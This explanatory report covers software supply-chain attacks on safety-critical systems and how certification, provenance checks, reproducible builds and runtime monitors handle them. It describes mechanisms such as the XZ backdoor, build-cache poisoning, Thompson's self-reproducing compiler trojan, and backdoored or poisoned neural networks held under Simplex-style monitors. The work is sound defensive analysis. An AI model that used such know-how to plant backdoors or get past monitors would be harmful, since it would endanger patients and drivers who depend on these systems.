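In medical software, IEC 62304 calls software not developed under the standard's process "software of unknown provenance", or SOUP. A manufacturer may use it but must record each item's name, supplier and version. For Classes B and C, the manufacturer must also specify what it needs the item to do and what hardware and software the item needs to run. If a failure of the item could contribute to a hazard, the manufacturer must check the supplier's published list of known bugs for that version.

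Despite the name, none of these steps requires the manufacturer to find out who really wrote the code or whether the released file matches the public source. Suppose the contouring company had reviewed XZ Utils in March 2024. It would have recorded the version, specified that the library should compress and decompress files correctly, and found that it did. Still following the procedure, its engineers might then have read about the Valgrind errors in version 5.6.0 and moved to 5.6.1, which Jia Tan had released as the fix but which was also backdoored.

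The work is also tedious. An engineer who spent half an hour checking each of 1,500 dependencies' bug lists would need 750 hours, or about 20 weeks. The inventory is still valuable, because once somebody exposes a malicious version, the company can quickly find the products that contain it.

### A billion hours without an incident

ISO 26262 lets a carmaker qualify an existing software component by specifying what it should do and testing that it does so, including when something goes wrong. At ASIL D, engineers also measure how much of the component's code the tests exercise. A component that met its specification but also did something malicious on a secret trigger would pass unless an engineer investigated the code that the tests never reached.

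A component with a long history may qualify through a "proven in use" argument. For ASIL D, the company has to show, with 70% confidence, that potentially dangerous incidents occur less than once in a billion hours. If incidents happen at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in T hours is

e^(−λT).

At a rate of one in a billion hours, this chance falls to 30% when T is about 1.2 billion hours. A million cars, each driven for 400 hours a year, would accumulate that many hours in three years.

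The assumption of a constant failure rate doesn't hold for planted code. Code with a start date, like that in the database packages published alongside Sharp7Extend, causes no failures before the date and could affect every car after it. Three years without a failure would show only that the date hadn't arrived. The argument does favour old, unchanged versions, which gives outsiders more time to discover a backdoor, but the calculation doesn't account for that.

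Much open-source software has neither suitable documentation nor such a record. *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Use of pre-existing software architectural elements* (ISO/PAS 8926, 2024) offers another route. Engineers classify a component by how complex it is and how uncertain they are about its development process. They must leave out unused functions or make sure that those functions can't interfere with safety. They must also determine that unintended behaviour is absent or that its risk is sufficiently low.

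Read literally, that last requirement covers a backdoor, and the document defines provenance as information about a program's origins, custody and ownership. But its classification is about ordinary faults, which an uncertain process may make more likely and complexity may make harder to find. A mature, widely tested library such as liblzma could look good on both measures. An assessor could use the document to justify asking hard questions about planted code, but would have to decide what evidence was enough.

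### Certifying Linux

Linux is difficult to certify because thousands of people wrote it without following a safety standard. Red Hat began with a small part, the Linux math library, which exida certified to ASIL B in June 2024. About a year later, exida certified the company's whole vehicle operating system.

The certificate covers a "safety element out of context", meaning Red Hat made assumptions about how a car would use the system. A carmaker has to check that those assumptions fit its vehicle. In January 2025 Red Hat also announced evidence of "freedom from interference", which means a fault in one program can't disrupt another, for example by overwriting its memory. This lets safety functions share a computer with less critical software.

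Such separation could also contain a compromised entertainment app, but measures that stop accidental faults from spreading may not stop a deliberate attack. Separation would offer little protection against malicious code in the operating system's kernel, because the kernel enforces it.

Red Hat wants certification to be continuous, so that it can update its vehicle system without starting again each time. This is worthwhile because a Linux system frozen for fifteen years would accumulate publicly known vulnerabilities, but every update could also bring in planted code. The vehicle system is based on Red Hat Enterprise Linux, which takes much of its software from Fedora. Pre-release versions of Fedora had included the XZ backdoor. ISO 26262 doesn't require an assessor to compare a library's release archive with its public repository, and even that comparison might not have exposed the backdoor.

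### A compiler under examination

Safety engineers use "tool qualification" to mean the evidence that a development tool is trustworthy. TÜV SÜD's qualification of Ferrocene, a Rust compiler, is good evidence that the compiler translates programs correctly, but weaker evidence that nobody has tampered with it.

Iskande, in *ISO 26262 Essentials*, sets out how a carmaker decides whether a tool needs qualification. For a compiler, the steps are:

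1. Decide whether a malfunction could put an error into a safety-related product or fail to detect one. A compiler can put one in, so its tool impact is TI2. (A tool that could do neither would be TI1.)
2. Judge how likely the company is to prevent or detect such an error. High confidence gives TD1, medium confidence TD2, and anything less TD3.
3. Combine the two ratings into a tool confidence level. TI2 with TD1 gives TCL1, which requires no qualification. With TD2 or TD3 the result is TCL2 or TCL3, and the company has to qualify the compiler.
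4. Choose a method of qualification. The options are a record of successful use, an evaluation of how the supplier developed the compiler, tests of the compiler itself, or development under a safety standard.

All these steps concern malfunctions. Suppose an attacker has altered the compiler so that it translates everything correctly except one carmaker's braking function, to which it adds a hidden trigger. The carmaker tests its compiled software thoroughly, so its engineers rate detection as TD1 and conclude that the compiler needs no qualification, but their tests don't contain the trigger. If they had rated detection lower and run a test suite on the compiler, they would still have found nothing wrong, because the suite wouldn't include that braking function.

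*Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) works through the qualification of a verification tool. It describes the aim as proving the tool's accuracy and treats a subset of the possible test cases as sufficient. That makes sense for accidental bugs, since a compiler that mishandles loops will probably mishandle many of them. But an attacker can design a malicious change to affect only cases outside the subset.

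Aviation has a separate standard for tools, DO-330. *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) explains that compilers and other development tools can introduce errors, while verification tools can only fail to detect them. A company must qualify a tool if it relies on the tool's output without fully checking that output. The strictest qualification level, TQL-1, is for development tools used on Level A software. Many aircraft makers avoid qualifying their compilers by testing the compiled program instead.

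Qualifying a tool under DO-330 requires a statement of what the tool should do, a plan for verifying it, a process for handling faults, and controls to ensure that developers use the qualified version. *ESBMC* (2026) lists these requirements for a program that checks code mathematically, and suggests qualifying one frozen version while developers keep working on another. According to *A Concept for a Qualifiable (Meta)-Modeling Framework Deployable in Systems and Tools* (2021), the company that uses the tool remains responsible for its qualification, which applies only to a specific use.

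Version control of this kind would help against an altered copy like the one of Xcode. A developer who downloaded the compiler from a file-sharing site would be breaking the rules, and the altered copy's checksum wouldn't match the qualified version's. The controls can't help if the attacker altered the compiler before qualification, because they would then ensure that everyone at the company used the altered version.

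Another approach is to check what the tool produces. A reader commenting on Iskande's article recommends producing the same output with different tools and comparing the results, and adds that the third edition of IEC 61508 may make this option more explicit. Two unrelated compilers are unlikely to contain the same planted change. But they produce different machine code from the same program, so engineers would have to compare how the two versions behave, and ordinary tests might not trigger the malicious behavior.

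Qualification is expensive, so companies have a strong reason to share it. *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (2026) argues that open-source compilers would let chipmakers reuse one another's evidence. A shared compiler would receive more scrutiny, but an undetected alteration would also reach more products. Chip-design tools are also vulnerable, and *Can SOLARBURST go silicon?* (2026) demonstrates three complete supply-chain attacks on them using only open-source software.

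### Accounting for every line

DO-178C is the best argument that certification would notice malicious code. Engineers have to trace each requirement to the code that implements it, and each piece of code back to a requirement. They write tests from the requirements and measure which parts of the program the tests exercise. At Level C, the tests must execute every statement. At Level B, they must also take each decision both ways, and at Level A, they must show that every condition within a decision can change its outcome.

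If some code never runs during testing, the engineers have to explain why. They may have forgotten a test or a requirement. If the code serves no purpose, they must remove it.

For example, an attacker might add a line that suppresses a stall warning below 300 metres after 1 June 2028. No requirement mentions a date, so no test would set one, and the coverage report would show that the condition was never true. An engineer would look for the requirement behind the condition and find none. At Level A, engineers also have to verify machine code that they can't trace directly to the source. The XZ backdoor was precompiled code with no visible source, so they would have found it hard to explain.

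Certification also applies to a specific version of the software. A manufacturer that assesses one release and keeps a controlled copy won't automatically receive a malicious update that appears on PyPI for an hour.

These rules would exclude much of the malicious code found so far, partly because they exclude most outside code. Few open-source packages come with detailed requirements, and a company that wanted to use 1,500 of them at Level A would have to write the requirements itself. This helps explain why the aerospace engineer told LeVasseur that his industry wanted to own all its code.

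Insiders are harder to exclude. Thomas asked whether IEC 61508 addresses them. An engineer with the right access could write a plausible requirement, the malicious code that implements it, and a test that passes. The coverage figures would look perfect, though an independent reviewer might object.

Coverage is also a weak test of a neural network. The code that runs the network is fairly short, and nearly all of it executes for any image, but most of the network's behaviour depends on the weights. Gu and colleagues' traffic-sign model could therefore have passed with 100% coverage and still misread about 90% of stop signs that had a yellow sticker.

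ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, addresses machine learning in road vehicles. It covers requirements for training data, analysis of where a model performs badly, testing, monitoring after release, and confidence in the software used to build the model. Like ISO 26262, it deals mainly with errors and inadequate performance. Checking the training data could still expose a crude attack, such as stop signs labelled as speed-limit signs, but a carmaker that downloads a trained model may never see that data.

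The 2025 draft of IEC 61508 groups AI software into classes according to how well existing safety methods can deal with it. The standard applies to Class I, and to Class II with additional requirements from another document. For Class III, it offers integrity levels only for the hardware that runs the software.

### The security standards

Because the safety standards leave most questions about attackers to security standards, a manufacturer normally needs both. The main ones approach outside software differently.

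| Standard | What the company has to do | What it has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/SAE 21434 (2021), road vehicles | Assess suppliers' ability to do security work, agree who is responsible for what, review documentation for off-the-shelf components, and manage tools that could affect security | What to accept from a volunteer project that has signed nothing |
| DO-326A (2014) and its companions DO-356A and DO-355A, aircraft | Analyse how unauthorised electronic interference, including malware, could endanger the aircraft, show that protections work, and maintain them in service | Where the analysis stops, including how far it extends into suppliers' computers |
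| IEC 62443-4-1 (2018), industrial control products | Manage the risks of all outside components, protect development systems and signing keys, and provide a way to verify the product's files | How closely to examine each component |
| IEC 81001-5-1 (2021), health software | Follow a similar process, adapted to the stages of IEC 62304, and decide how much responsibility to take for the security of each outside component | Which components to maintain itself |

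IEC 62443-4-1 comes closest to addressing the attacks of 2026 because it covers the build system as well as the product. A company that applied it properly would have had good reason to keep a scanner such as Trivy away from its publishing credentials. But an assessor mainly checks that the company has a suitable process and follows it. LiteLLM strengthened its release process after the March attack. In October it relaxed one of the new approval rules, and a second attack that same week exploited the looser rule to publish a malicious version.

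ISO/SAE 21434 suits the car industry, where manufacturers can make suppliers answer questions before giving them a contract. Lasse Collin had no contract with the companies that used XZ. A carmaker that assessed the project in 2023 from public information would have got a good impression from its regular releases, fuzz testing and helpful second maintainer, but the backdoor's author was responsible for much of that impression.

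Machine builders have a narrower document, IEC TS 63074. According to BSI, it focuses on intentional malicious actions that could affect a machine's safety controls, but it doesn't cover security requirements for designing the devices inside those controls. A machine builder therefore depends on the devices' manufacturers to make them secure, and those manufacturers may depend on the maker of a compiler or a library.

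IEC's *Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* (2019) gives guidance on using IEC 61508 and IEC 62443 together. This coordination is needed because, as BSI warns, each discipline may assume that the other has dealt with a threat. A safety engineer may qualify a compiler for accuracy and leave tampering to the security team, while the security team sees that the compiler is qualified and moves on to the network. Unless the company assigns someone to check that the compiler on the build server is the one its maker released, the check may not happen.

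## How can a developer check where a component came from and how it was built?

A developer can check whether a file has changed since somebody approved it, which account or build system published it, and whether the public source code produces it. Each check needs its own control. None of the checks can show that the source code is harmless, so a malicious maintainer can pass them all. Attackers who hijack an honest project's build pipeline can pass most of them.

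### Fixing the version

Installers usually fetch the newest version of a package that meets a project's requirements. A developer can instead "pin" the package by naming one exact version. A lockfile pins every dependency of a project, including the dependencies of its dependencies, and usually records a hash of each file. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from the file's contents. Any change to the file changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash.

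A version label gives much less protection than a hash, because an attacker can redirect the label to different code. Attackers did this to Trivy's GitHub add-on in March 2026, but they could not have fooled a project that had pinned the hash of the old code.

Pinning also stops a dependency from changing after a reviewer has approved it. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a demonstration by researchers at SafeDep, a security company, in which a script requested a package without specifying a version. At the time of the review, the package was harmless or didn't exist yet, so no reviewer could have found malicious code in it. An attacker could later publish a malicious version, which the script would install the next time it ran.

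A pinned hash proves only that the file has not changed since it was pinned. A developer who created a lockfile at noon UTC on 21 October could have pinned LiteLLM's malicious version 1.107.0 with a correct hash.

### Waiting a week

Automatic update tools can install a malicious version within minutes of its release, before anyone has examined it. In November 2025 the developer William Woodruff argued for "cooldowns", settings that make an installer or update tool ignore any version younger than a chosen age. *Package managers need to cool down* (2026) reports that eight of the ten attacks he examined had a window of less than a week.

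A seven-day wait works if somebody else discovers the malicious version, and the registry removes it, within seven days.

| Malicious release | Time until removal or discovery | Would seven days have avoided it? |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | about 40 minutes, by LiteLLM's estimate | yes |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | 104 minutes on PyPI | yes |
| chalk, debug and other npm packages, September 2025 | about 2 hours | yes |
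| torchtriton, December 2022 | about 5 days | yes, but three days would not always have been enough |
| XZ Utils, 2024 | about 5 weeks | no |
| Sharp7Extend, 2024–25 | more than a year | no |

GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* cites a review of 21 widely reported incidents and concludes that waiting before installing new releases could have filtered out most of the short-lived ones. It adds that a wait does little against dormant backdoors, sabotage by maintainers or compromised build systems. This is too pessimistic about compromised build systems, since LiteLLM's October release came from one and a wait of a few hours would have avoided it. Whether a wait helps depends on how soon someone notices the malicious code, however the attacker inserted it.

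These times were measured while many people were installing new versions immediately. *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* objects that people who wait are using everyone else as guinea pigs. How much this matters depends on how attacks are found. StepSecurity detected a large npm attack in May 2026 with an automated tool, which doesn't need anyone to fall victim first. But people discovered the March attack on LiteLLM because a laptop froze, and the one on XZ Utils because logins were slow. If everyone had waited a week to install those versions, the discoveries might have come a week later.

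The same critic suggests that registries hold every new release in a queue before anyone can install it. The delay would give scanners time to examine the release and maintainers time to notice if someone had published it from a stolen account. This would require a lot of scanning, since PyPI receives 700 to 800 new projects a day and relies on outside researchers to help scan them (PyPI, 2026).

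Waiting also delays security fixes. A seven-day wait matters little to a device maker that needs three months to test an update, but it could leave a public web server open to attack through a flaw that criminals are already using. GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026) announced a three-day wait for ordinary updates from Dependabot, its automatic update tool, and no wait for security updates. That exemption helps only when someone has identified the new version as a security fix. It also leaves developers exposed if the security fix is itself malicious.

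Few projects set a waiting period for updates before GitHub changed the default. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular projects that used Dependabot and found that 135, about 9%, had set one by the end of April 2026. Seven days was the most common choice, and none of the 135 had abandoned the feature entirely. Many had added it because an automated checker flagged that it was missing, which suggests that a default will increase adoption more than advice will.

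A waiting period set in Dependabot doesn't apply when a developer types an install command. The contouring company could also set one in pip, which gained the feature in 2026. NuGet, where Sharp7Extend appeared, had only an open request for the feature when *Package managers need to cool down* surveyed package managers.

### An inventory and its gaps

A company needs a record of each component in its products. A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of components that gives each one's name, version, supplier and relationship to the others. The two main formats are SPDX and CycloneDX. If the list is accurate, the company can search thousands of products for a bad version in minutes, but an SBOM doesn't prove that a component is safe.

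SBOM tools usually identify a project's packages from the files in which developers declare their dependencies, and different tools produce very different lists. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap*, ran six tools on 3,287 software projects. The average agreement between pairs of tools on which packages a project contained was 7.8% for C and C++, 12.8% for Java and 10.1% for Python. When they repeated the test a year later with newer versions of the tools, each tool's results matched its earlier ones on only about half the packages, on average.

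The tools can disagree on nine entries in ten without all of those entries being wrong, because some of the disagreement comes from the formats. SPDX, for example, lists the product itself alongside its dependencies, while CycloneDX puts it elsewhere. But the differences are too large for a company to treat one tool's output as complete. Agreement was lowest for C and C++, the usual languages of braking and flight-control software. Projects in these languages have fewer package-manager records for the tools to read.

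In *Beyond Compliance*, Bhuiyan, Besbes and colleagues (2026) examined the SBOMs that GitHub automatically generates for 10,000 popular projects in ten languages. None contained all the minimum information that the US telecommunications agency NTIA recommends, because they left out suppliers. They also listed transitive dependencies only when the package that brought them in had a stated version. If the contouring company's project file lists "numpy" with no version, the tool can't determine which version went to hospitals. Pinning every version would improve the company's SBOM too.

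Attackers could also manipulate the contents of an SBOM. *Software Bill of Materials in Software Supply Chain Security* (2025), a literature review, cites research on doing this through "parser confusion", which exploits differences in how programs interpret the same file. Even without such tampering, a tool that lists declared packages would have correctly listed XZ Utils 5.6.1 but missed the code hidden in its test data.

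### Who published it

A digital signature on a package shows that somebody with a particular secret key approved that exact file. Maven Central, the main Java registry, requires one on every file. A signature is of little use to a developer who doesn't know whose key should have made it, and an attacker who steals a long-lived key can sign anything until somebody revokes the key.

npm and PyPI offer a method called trusted publishing, which avoids storing a publishing password on the build server. It works in three steps:

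1. The maintainer registers one GitHub workflow (an automated script) with the registry as the project's publisher.
2. When the workflow runs, GitHub gives it a temporary identity token, which states the repository and workflow it belongs to.
3. The registry checks the token against the registration and lets the workflow publish for a few minutes.

The workflow can also sign a record of the build, called an attestation. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (2026) explains that a service called Sigstore replaces the long-lived signing key with a short-lived certificate tied to the workflow's identity. Sigstore puts signatures in a public log, where maintainers can look for any they didn't make.

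Trusted publishing would have blocked the second attack on Ultralytics, which used an old publishing token, if the project had also cancelled all such tokens. But anyone who can control the release workflow can still publish. IT-Administrator lists trusted publishing among the measures LiteLLM took after March, yet in October the attacker started the release workflow with a stolen GitHub token. Jensen and Wang point out that the attacker could also have used this token, which belonged to an owner, to remove LiteLLM's two-person approval rule.

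Malicious code can also request temporary tokens, as the code in Microsoft's Agent Framework tried to do in November. Eric Paulsen of the software company Coder told Help Net Security that a build system that can request tokens "is itself a credential". He recommends deleting the build environment after each job, limiting credentials to an hour, and blocking connections to addresses not on an approved list. StepSecurity warned in the same article that replacing stored passwords doesn't cancel tokens that a service has already issued.

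### How it was built

Provenance is a verifiable record of where a file came from and how it was built. In-toto, an open framework, lets a company record every step. For the contouring program, the record could work like this:

1. A reviewer signs the hash of the approved source code.
2. The build server signs the hash of the source it received and the hash of the program it made.
3. The release engineer signs the hash of the program and the hash of the finished installer.

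Before installing the update, the hospital's computer checks that the right person or machine signed each step. It also compares hashes to check that what left one step is what entered the next. This comparison detects a program swapped between steps 2 and 3, but not one altered during step 2.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) sets levels for how far a user can trust a build record. Build Level 1 requires that a record exists. At Level 2, a hosted build service creates and signs the record, which makes it hard for an outsider to fake. Level 3 also requires the service to isolate builds, so that one build can't affect another or access the key that signs the records.

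A May 2026 attack on TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries whose npm releases carried provenance, showed why isolation matters. According to the SLSA project's own analysis (SLSA, 2026), the attackers proposed a change to TanStack, and a badly configured workflow ran their code with TanStack's permissions. The code left altered files in a cache, a store of files that later builds reuse to save time. When the real release workflow used the cache, code in the altered files took the workflow's identity token from memory and published directly to npm.

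*CVE-2026-45321*, an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, records 84 malicious versions of 42 packages, all published within about six minutes as part of the Mini Shai-Hulud campaign. Each had a genuine provenance record with the correct repository, workflow and branch.

Kurmi (2026), of StepSecurity, reported that the packages had valid Level 3 provenance. SLSA disputes this, saying that npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2 and that a real Level 3 service would have blocked the cache attack. SLSA has an interest in defending its levels, but its technical point is sound, because Level 3 explicitly forbids one build from inserting files into another build's cache. SLSA also concedes that an attacker who fully controls the code inside a trusted build can still produce a valid provenance record.

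AsyncAPI is another case like TanStack. White Cloud Security's *AsyncAPI CI/CD Compromise* (2026), a summary of analyses by Microsoft and Datadog, reports that in July attackers used the project's own workflows to publish four malicious packages with valid provenance.

A provenance record is still useful if someone compares it with what it ought to contain. According to Help Net Security, the build record for LiteLLM's malicious October server image named the lookalike repository. Tools that accepted only the correct repository would have rejected the image, but it would have passed a check for a valid signature alone. TanStack's malicious packages would have passed both checks. The only visible oddity was that both workflow runs that published them ended in failure. An alert for this could have revealed the attack within minutes, according to SLSA.

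Many packages have no provenance to check. PyPI's review of 2025 reported that about 17% of that year's uploads had an attestation. The share of packages with attestations may differ, because a few busy projects can account for most uploads. In three of the samples in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, three packages accounted for 60% to 71% of all npm releases. But if coverage is anywhere near 17%, the contouring company can't refuse every package without provenance and still build its product. It could at least investigate when a package that has always had provenance arrives without it.

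### Building it again

Reproducible builds let outsiders check a published file against its source code without trusting the original build server. IT-Administrator notes that LiteLLM's official source code for version 1.107.0 on GitHub was clean. An independent rebuild from it would therefore have differed from the poisoned package. That difference would have been conclusive evidence of tampering only if LiteLLM's builds were normally reproducible.

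Many builds are unreproducible because of small, harmless details, such as a compiler that puts the date in its output or a packaging tool that stores files in whatever order the disk returns them. Developers fix these one at a time, and Linux distributions have made good progress. Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2025), in *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?*, rebuilt more than 700,000 packages from old snapshots of nixpkgs, the collection behind NixOS. Between 69% and 91% came out identical, depending on the snapshot, and the share trended upward from 2017 to 2023. Dates caused about 15% of the failures.

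Those rates are high enough to be useful, but if 9% of builds failed to match, a product with 1,500 components would still have at least 135 that nobody could check this way. A company could focus on the components closest to a safety function.

Google's OSS Rebuild project rebuilds popular packages from PyPI, npm and the Rust registry. SLSA suggests that users could download packages from an independent rebuilder, so that an attack on the original build server wouldn't reach them. They would then have to trust the rebuilder, and rebuilding wouldn't remove malicious code that was already in the source archive, as it was with XZ Utils.

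### Thompson's compiler

A rebuild can also reproduce malicious code that isn't in the source. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, explained how in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. He had read about the possibility in the Air Force's review of Multics.

The attack depends on the fact that developers often write a compiler in its own language. To make a new version of a C compiler written in C, they compile its source code with the old version. Thompson's attack went as follows:

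1. He changed the compiler's source code so that when it compiled the Unix login program, it added a secret password that would open any account. The login program's own source code stayed clean.
2. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed this. So he added a second change, which recognised when the compiler was compiling a compiler and inserted both changes into the result.
3. He compiled this altered source code and installed the result as the system's compiler.
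4. He removed both changes from the source code.

After step 4, the source code of the compiler and the login program was clean. But anyone who recompiled the compiler had to use the installed one, which put both changes into the new compiler. Recompiling the login program then added the secret password again. Two people who used copies of that compiler could get identical results from a reproducible build and wrongly conclude that nobody had tampered with the program.

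### Two compilers, used twice

To check whether a compiler is malicious, David A. Wheeler proposed compiling twice, a method he called diverse double-compiling. He published it in 2005 and developed it in his 2009 dissertation. Simply comparing the output of two unrelated compilers can't show whether one is malicious, because compilers that haven't been tampered with also produce different output.

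An engineer who suspects a compiler can compile its source code with a second compiler. The resulting compiler, stage 1, should behave as the source code specifies, though its machine code differs from the suspect compiler's because the second compiler generated it. The engineer then uses stage 1 to compile the same source code. The result, stage 2, should match the suspect compiler exactly, because both come from the same source code, compiled by compilers that behave the same way.

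For example, suppose the codes 10 and 20 both mean "add" on a certain machine. The suspect compiler's source code contains a single "add", and its rule is to translate "add" as 10. The second compiler translates it as 20. An attacker's hidden code appears as 99.

| | Honest compiler | Altered compiler |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler under suspicion | 10 | 10 99 |
| Stage 1: source compiled by the second compiler | 20 | 20 |
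| Stage 2: source compiled by stage 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Does stage 2 match the suspect? | yes | no |

The suspect compiler takes no part in making stage 1 or stage 2, so it has no opportunity to insert the 99.

The method rests on several assumptions:

- The second compiler has no hidden code that affects this particular source code. It may be slow, or have unrelated faults.
- The engineer has the exact source code and settings that supposedly produced the suspect compiler.
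- The suspect compiler gives the same output every time it compiles the same input. If it adds the date, for example, an honest compiler will fail the test.
- The second compiler can handle every language feature in the source code.
- The computer that runs the test, and the program that compares the files, are honest.

Wheeler used the method on the GNU C compiler, with Intel's compiler as the second one. The method is harder to apply to Rust, which has fewer independent compilers. If the supplier of a qualified compiler published the result of this test, a carmaker would have evidence against tampering that ordinary qualification doesn't provide. However, the test shows only that the compiler matches its source code. If Jia Tan had maintained a compiler and put the malicious change openly in its source, stage 2 would have contained the change and still matched the compiler being tested.

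### Models and their data

Some of the same controls work on the contouring company's most important download, a file of weights. In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool for signing models. It calculates a hash of every file in the model's folder, puts the hashes in a list and signs the list. If someone replaces the weights on a model hub, or edits the Python code that comes with them, the signature no longer matches.

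The signature no longer applies once the company changes the file. Converting a pickle to safetensors changes its hash, and so does compiling the model for a particular processor. The company would have to record each conversion separately, with the hashes of the input and output files, and sign the record. Otherwise a hospital could confirm only that the company had once downloaded a genuine model.

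The CycloneDX and SPDX formats can also describe models and datasets. A record of a model in one of these formats, often called an AI bill of materials, can list the model's design, its training data, and the model it was adapted from. If researchers later found that somebody had poisoned a public collection of CT scans, a company with these records could search them for models trained on those scans.

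A company that downloads a model has to take the publisher's word for what data it was trained on. A tool can find a program's dependencies by reading its lockfile, but nobody can recover a complete list of training data from a model's weights. Rebuilding the model is rarely a practical check. Training can be very expensive, the data may be private, and graphics processors often add numbers in a slightly different order each time, so two training runs may produce different weights even if nobody has tampered with either. A company training its own model could make it more reproducible by fixing the random numbers and using settings that always calculate in the same order, though this usually slows training. For a downloaded model, the best evidence available is generally a valid signature and a plausible list of training data, but a model with both can still have a backdoor in its weights.

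### Updates on the road

A component finally reaches the product through the manufacturer's update system. An ordinary signature doesn't show that an update is current, because old updates have genuine signatures too. An attacker who controls the network could send a car last year's software, with a flaw that is now public, or keep reporting that no update exists.

The Update Framework (TUF) closes this gap by dividing the work among four roles with separate keys. The root role lists the keys that devices should trust. The targets role lists the approved files and their hashes. The snapshot role specifies which lists belong together, and the timestamp role frequently signs a new statement so that devices can detect when their information is out of date. Devices also refuse any list older than the last one they accepted.

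TUF can require several keys for one role. If an attacker has a 1% chance of stealing any one key, and an update needs two of three, the chance of stealing enough is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003,

or 0.03%. This holds only if the thefts are independent. If all three keys are on one build server, the figure goes back to about 1%.

Cars need a more elaborate system because each one contains dozens of small computers from different suppliers. Uptane, which researchers at New York University and two other institutions designed for vehicles, adapts TUF by using two repositories. The image repository lists all the software the manufacturer has approved, and people sign that list with keys they keep offline. The director repository, which has to be online, selects the software each car should install from that list. A computer that carries out Uptane's full check installs software only if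 the information about it in both repositories matches.

An attacker who takes over the director can't make such a computer run unapproved code, but could withhold updates or send it an unsuitable combination of approved ones. The smallest computers may check only the director's signature and rely on the car's main update computer for the other checks. An attacker who controlled both the director and the main computer could therefore put malicious software on them.

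Uptane delivers software that the manufacturer has already approved. If an image contains a poisoned library when the manufacturer signs it, Uptane will deliver that image securely to every car. Uptane would also be the quickest safe way to deliver the repaired version.

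## How can a safety argument allow for a compromised component?

A component can pass every check on its origin and still be malicious. Safety engineers can plan for this as they plan for a broken part, by assuming that one component is malicious and asking what would still prevent an injury. The protection might be a barrier around the component, a simpler controller that can override it, a second system that does the same job, or a person who checks the result. Each protects against only some attacks, and none is much use if it depends on the component it guards against.

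### Limiting what a component can reach

Least privilege means giving each program only the access it needs. The contouring model only has to read a scan and write an outline, so the company can run it in an isolated environment without access to the internet, the hospital's passwords or the rest of the workstation's files. Malicious code in one of the model's packages could then steal very little.

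Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, apply this idea to robots and vehicles. They treat the neural network as untrustworthy, along with everything needed to run it, including Linux, frameworks such as PyTorch and their third-party libraries. A hypervisor, a small program that divides one computer into separate virtual machines, keeps all of this apart from the code that reads the sensors and drives the motors. If the hypervisor detects strange behaviour in a virtual machine, it can shut the machine down and restore a trusted backup. (A backup made after the poisoned package arrived would contain the package too.)

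*no safety without cyber security* (2020) argues that the operating system that isolates components must be as highly assured as the critical components, because an attacker who controls it can bypass the isolation. The author, who openly supports the seL4 kernel, recommends it because it comes with a mathematical proof that its code is correct.

An isolated component can still do harm through the channel it is allowed to use. A poisoned model can draw a spinal cord in the wrong place even if it has no access to passwords. Guidance from the University of York gives a similar example, in which false data sent to a vehicle's speed planner could make the vehicle hit an obstacle that its lidar had already detected.

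### A simple monitor over a complex controller

The Simplex architecture lets a machine use a controller that nobody has fully verified. A complex controller normally runs the machine. A much simpler safety controller can only do something safe, such as braking. A decision module monitors the machine and switches to the safety controller when the machine gets close to an unsafe state.

Suppose a warehouse vehicle can't go faster than 2 metres per second and brakes at 1 metre per second squared. Ten times a second, the decision module works out what would happen if the complex controller kept control for one more interval and the safety controller then braked. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes this kind of check. The vehicle would travel up to

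2 × 0.1 + 2² ÷ (2 × 1) = 2.2 metres.

The decision module therefore takes over when a stationary obstacle is 2.2 metres away. It doesn't have to detect whether a bug, a backdoor or bad lighting is making the complex controller drive towards the obstacle.

Engineers first used Simplex to guard against mistakes, and *S3A* (Mohan, Bak and colleagues, 2012) used it against malware. In early designs, the complex controller, safety controller and decision module all ran on the same operating system, so an attacker who controlled that system could disable the protection. *S3A* put the decision module and safety controller on a separate chip. The chip also timed the complex controller's code, and on the test system it could detect intrusions that changed the running time by as little as 0.6 microseconds.

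Freund found the XZ backdoor because it caused a delay, but timing would not reveal poisoned weights, because a network of a given design does essentially the same calculations whatever its weights are. Timing would also miss malicious code that was already present when engineers measured the normal running time.

A monitor can only enforce rules that engineers can write down. The contouring company could reject a spinal cord outline that has a gap or extends outside the body. But it can't write a simple rule for where a particular patient's cord is, which is why it uses a model.

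Simplex also needs a safe action to fall back on. A warehouse vehicle can usually stop, but an aircraft in flight can't. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which prevents aircraft from flying into the ground by rolling and then pulling up. An attacker may exploit the fallback. The York guidance warns that an unnecessary emergency stop could leave a vehicle in the middle of a junction.

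The safety controller normally has to be proved correct in advance, which rules out most borrowed code. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues replace that proof with checks while the system is running (*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, 2021). In one case study, groups of F-16 aircraft controlled by neural networks avoided colliding even though the networks sometimes gave unsafe commands. With these checks, engineers have to trust less code, but they still have to trust the checker and the data it receives.

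### Two channels with something in common

Diverse redundancy means doing the same job in two different ways and comparing the results. Comparing the outlines from two vendors' contouring programs would expose an attack on one of them, but not an attack on a package that both use.

The risk that both programs will be wrong together depends heavily on how much they share. Suppose each has 1,500 dependencies, 300 of them in common, and each dependency has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being compromised in a year, as guessed earlier. The chance that an attacker compromises at least one shared dependency is about 0.3%. The chance that both programs are compromised through their separate dependencies is about 1.2% × 1.2%, or 0.014%. The shared fifth of each program accounts for nearly all the joint risk.

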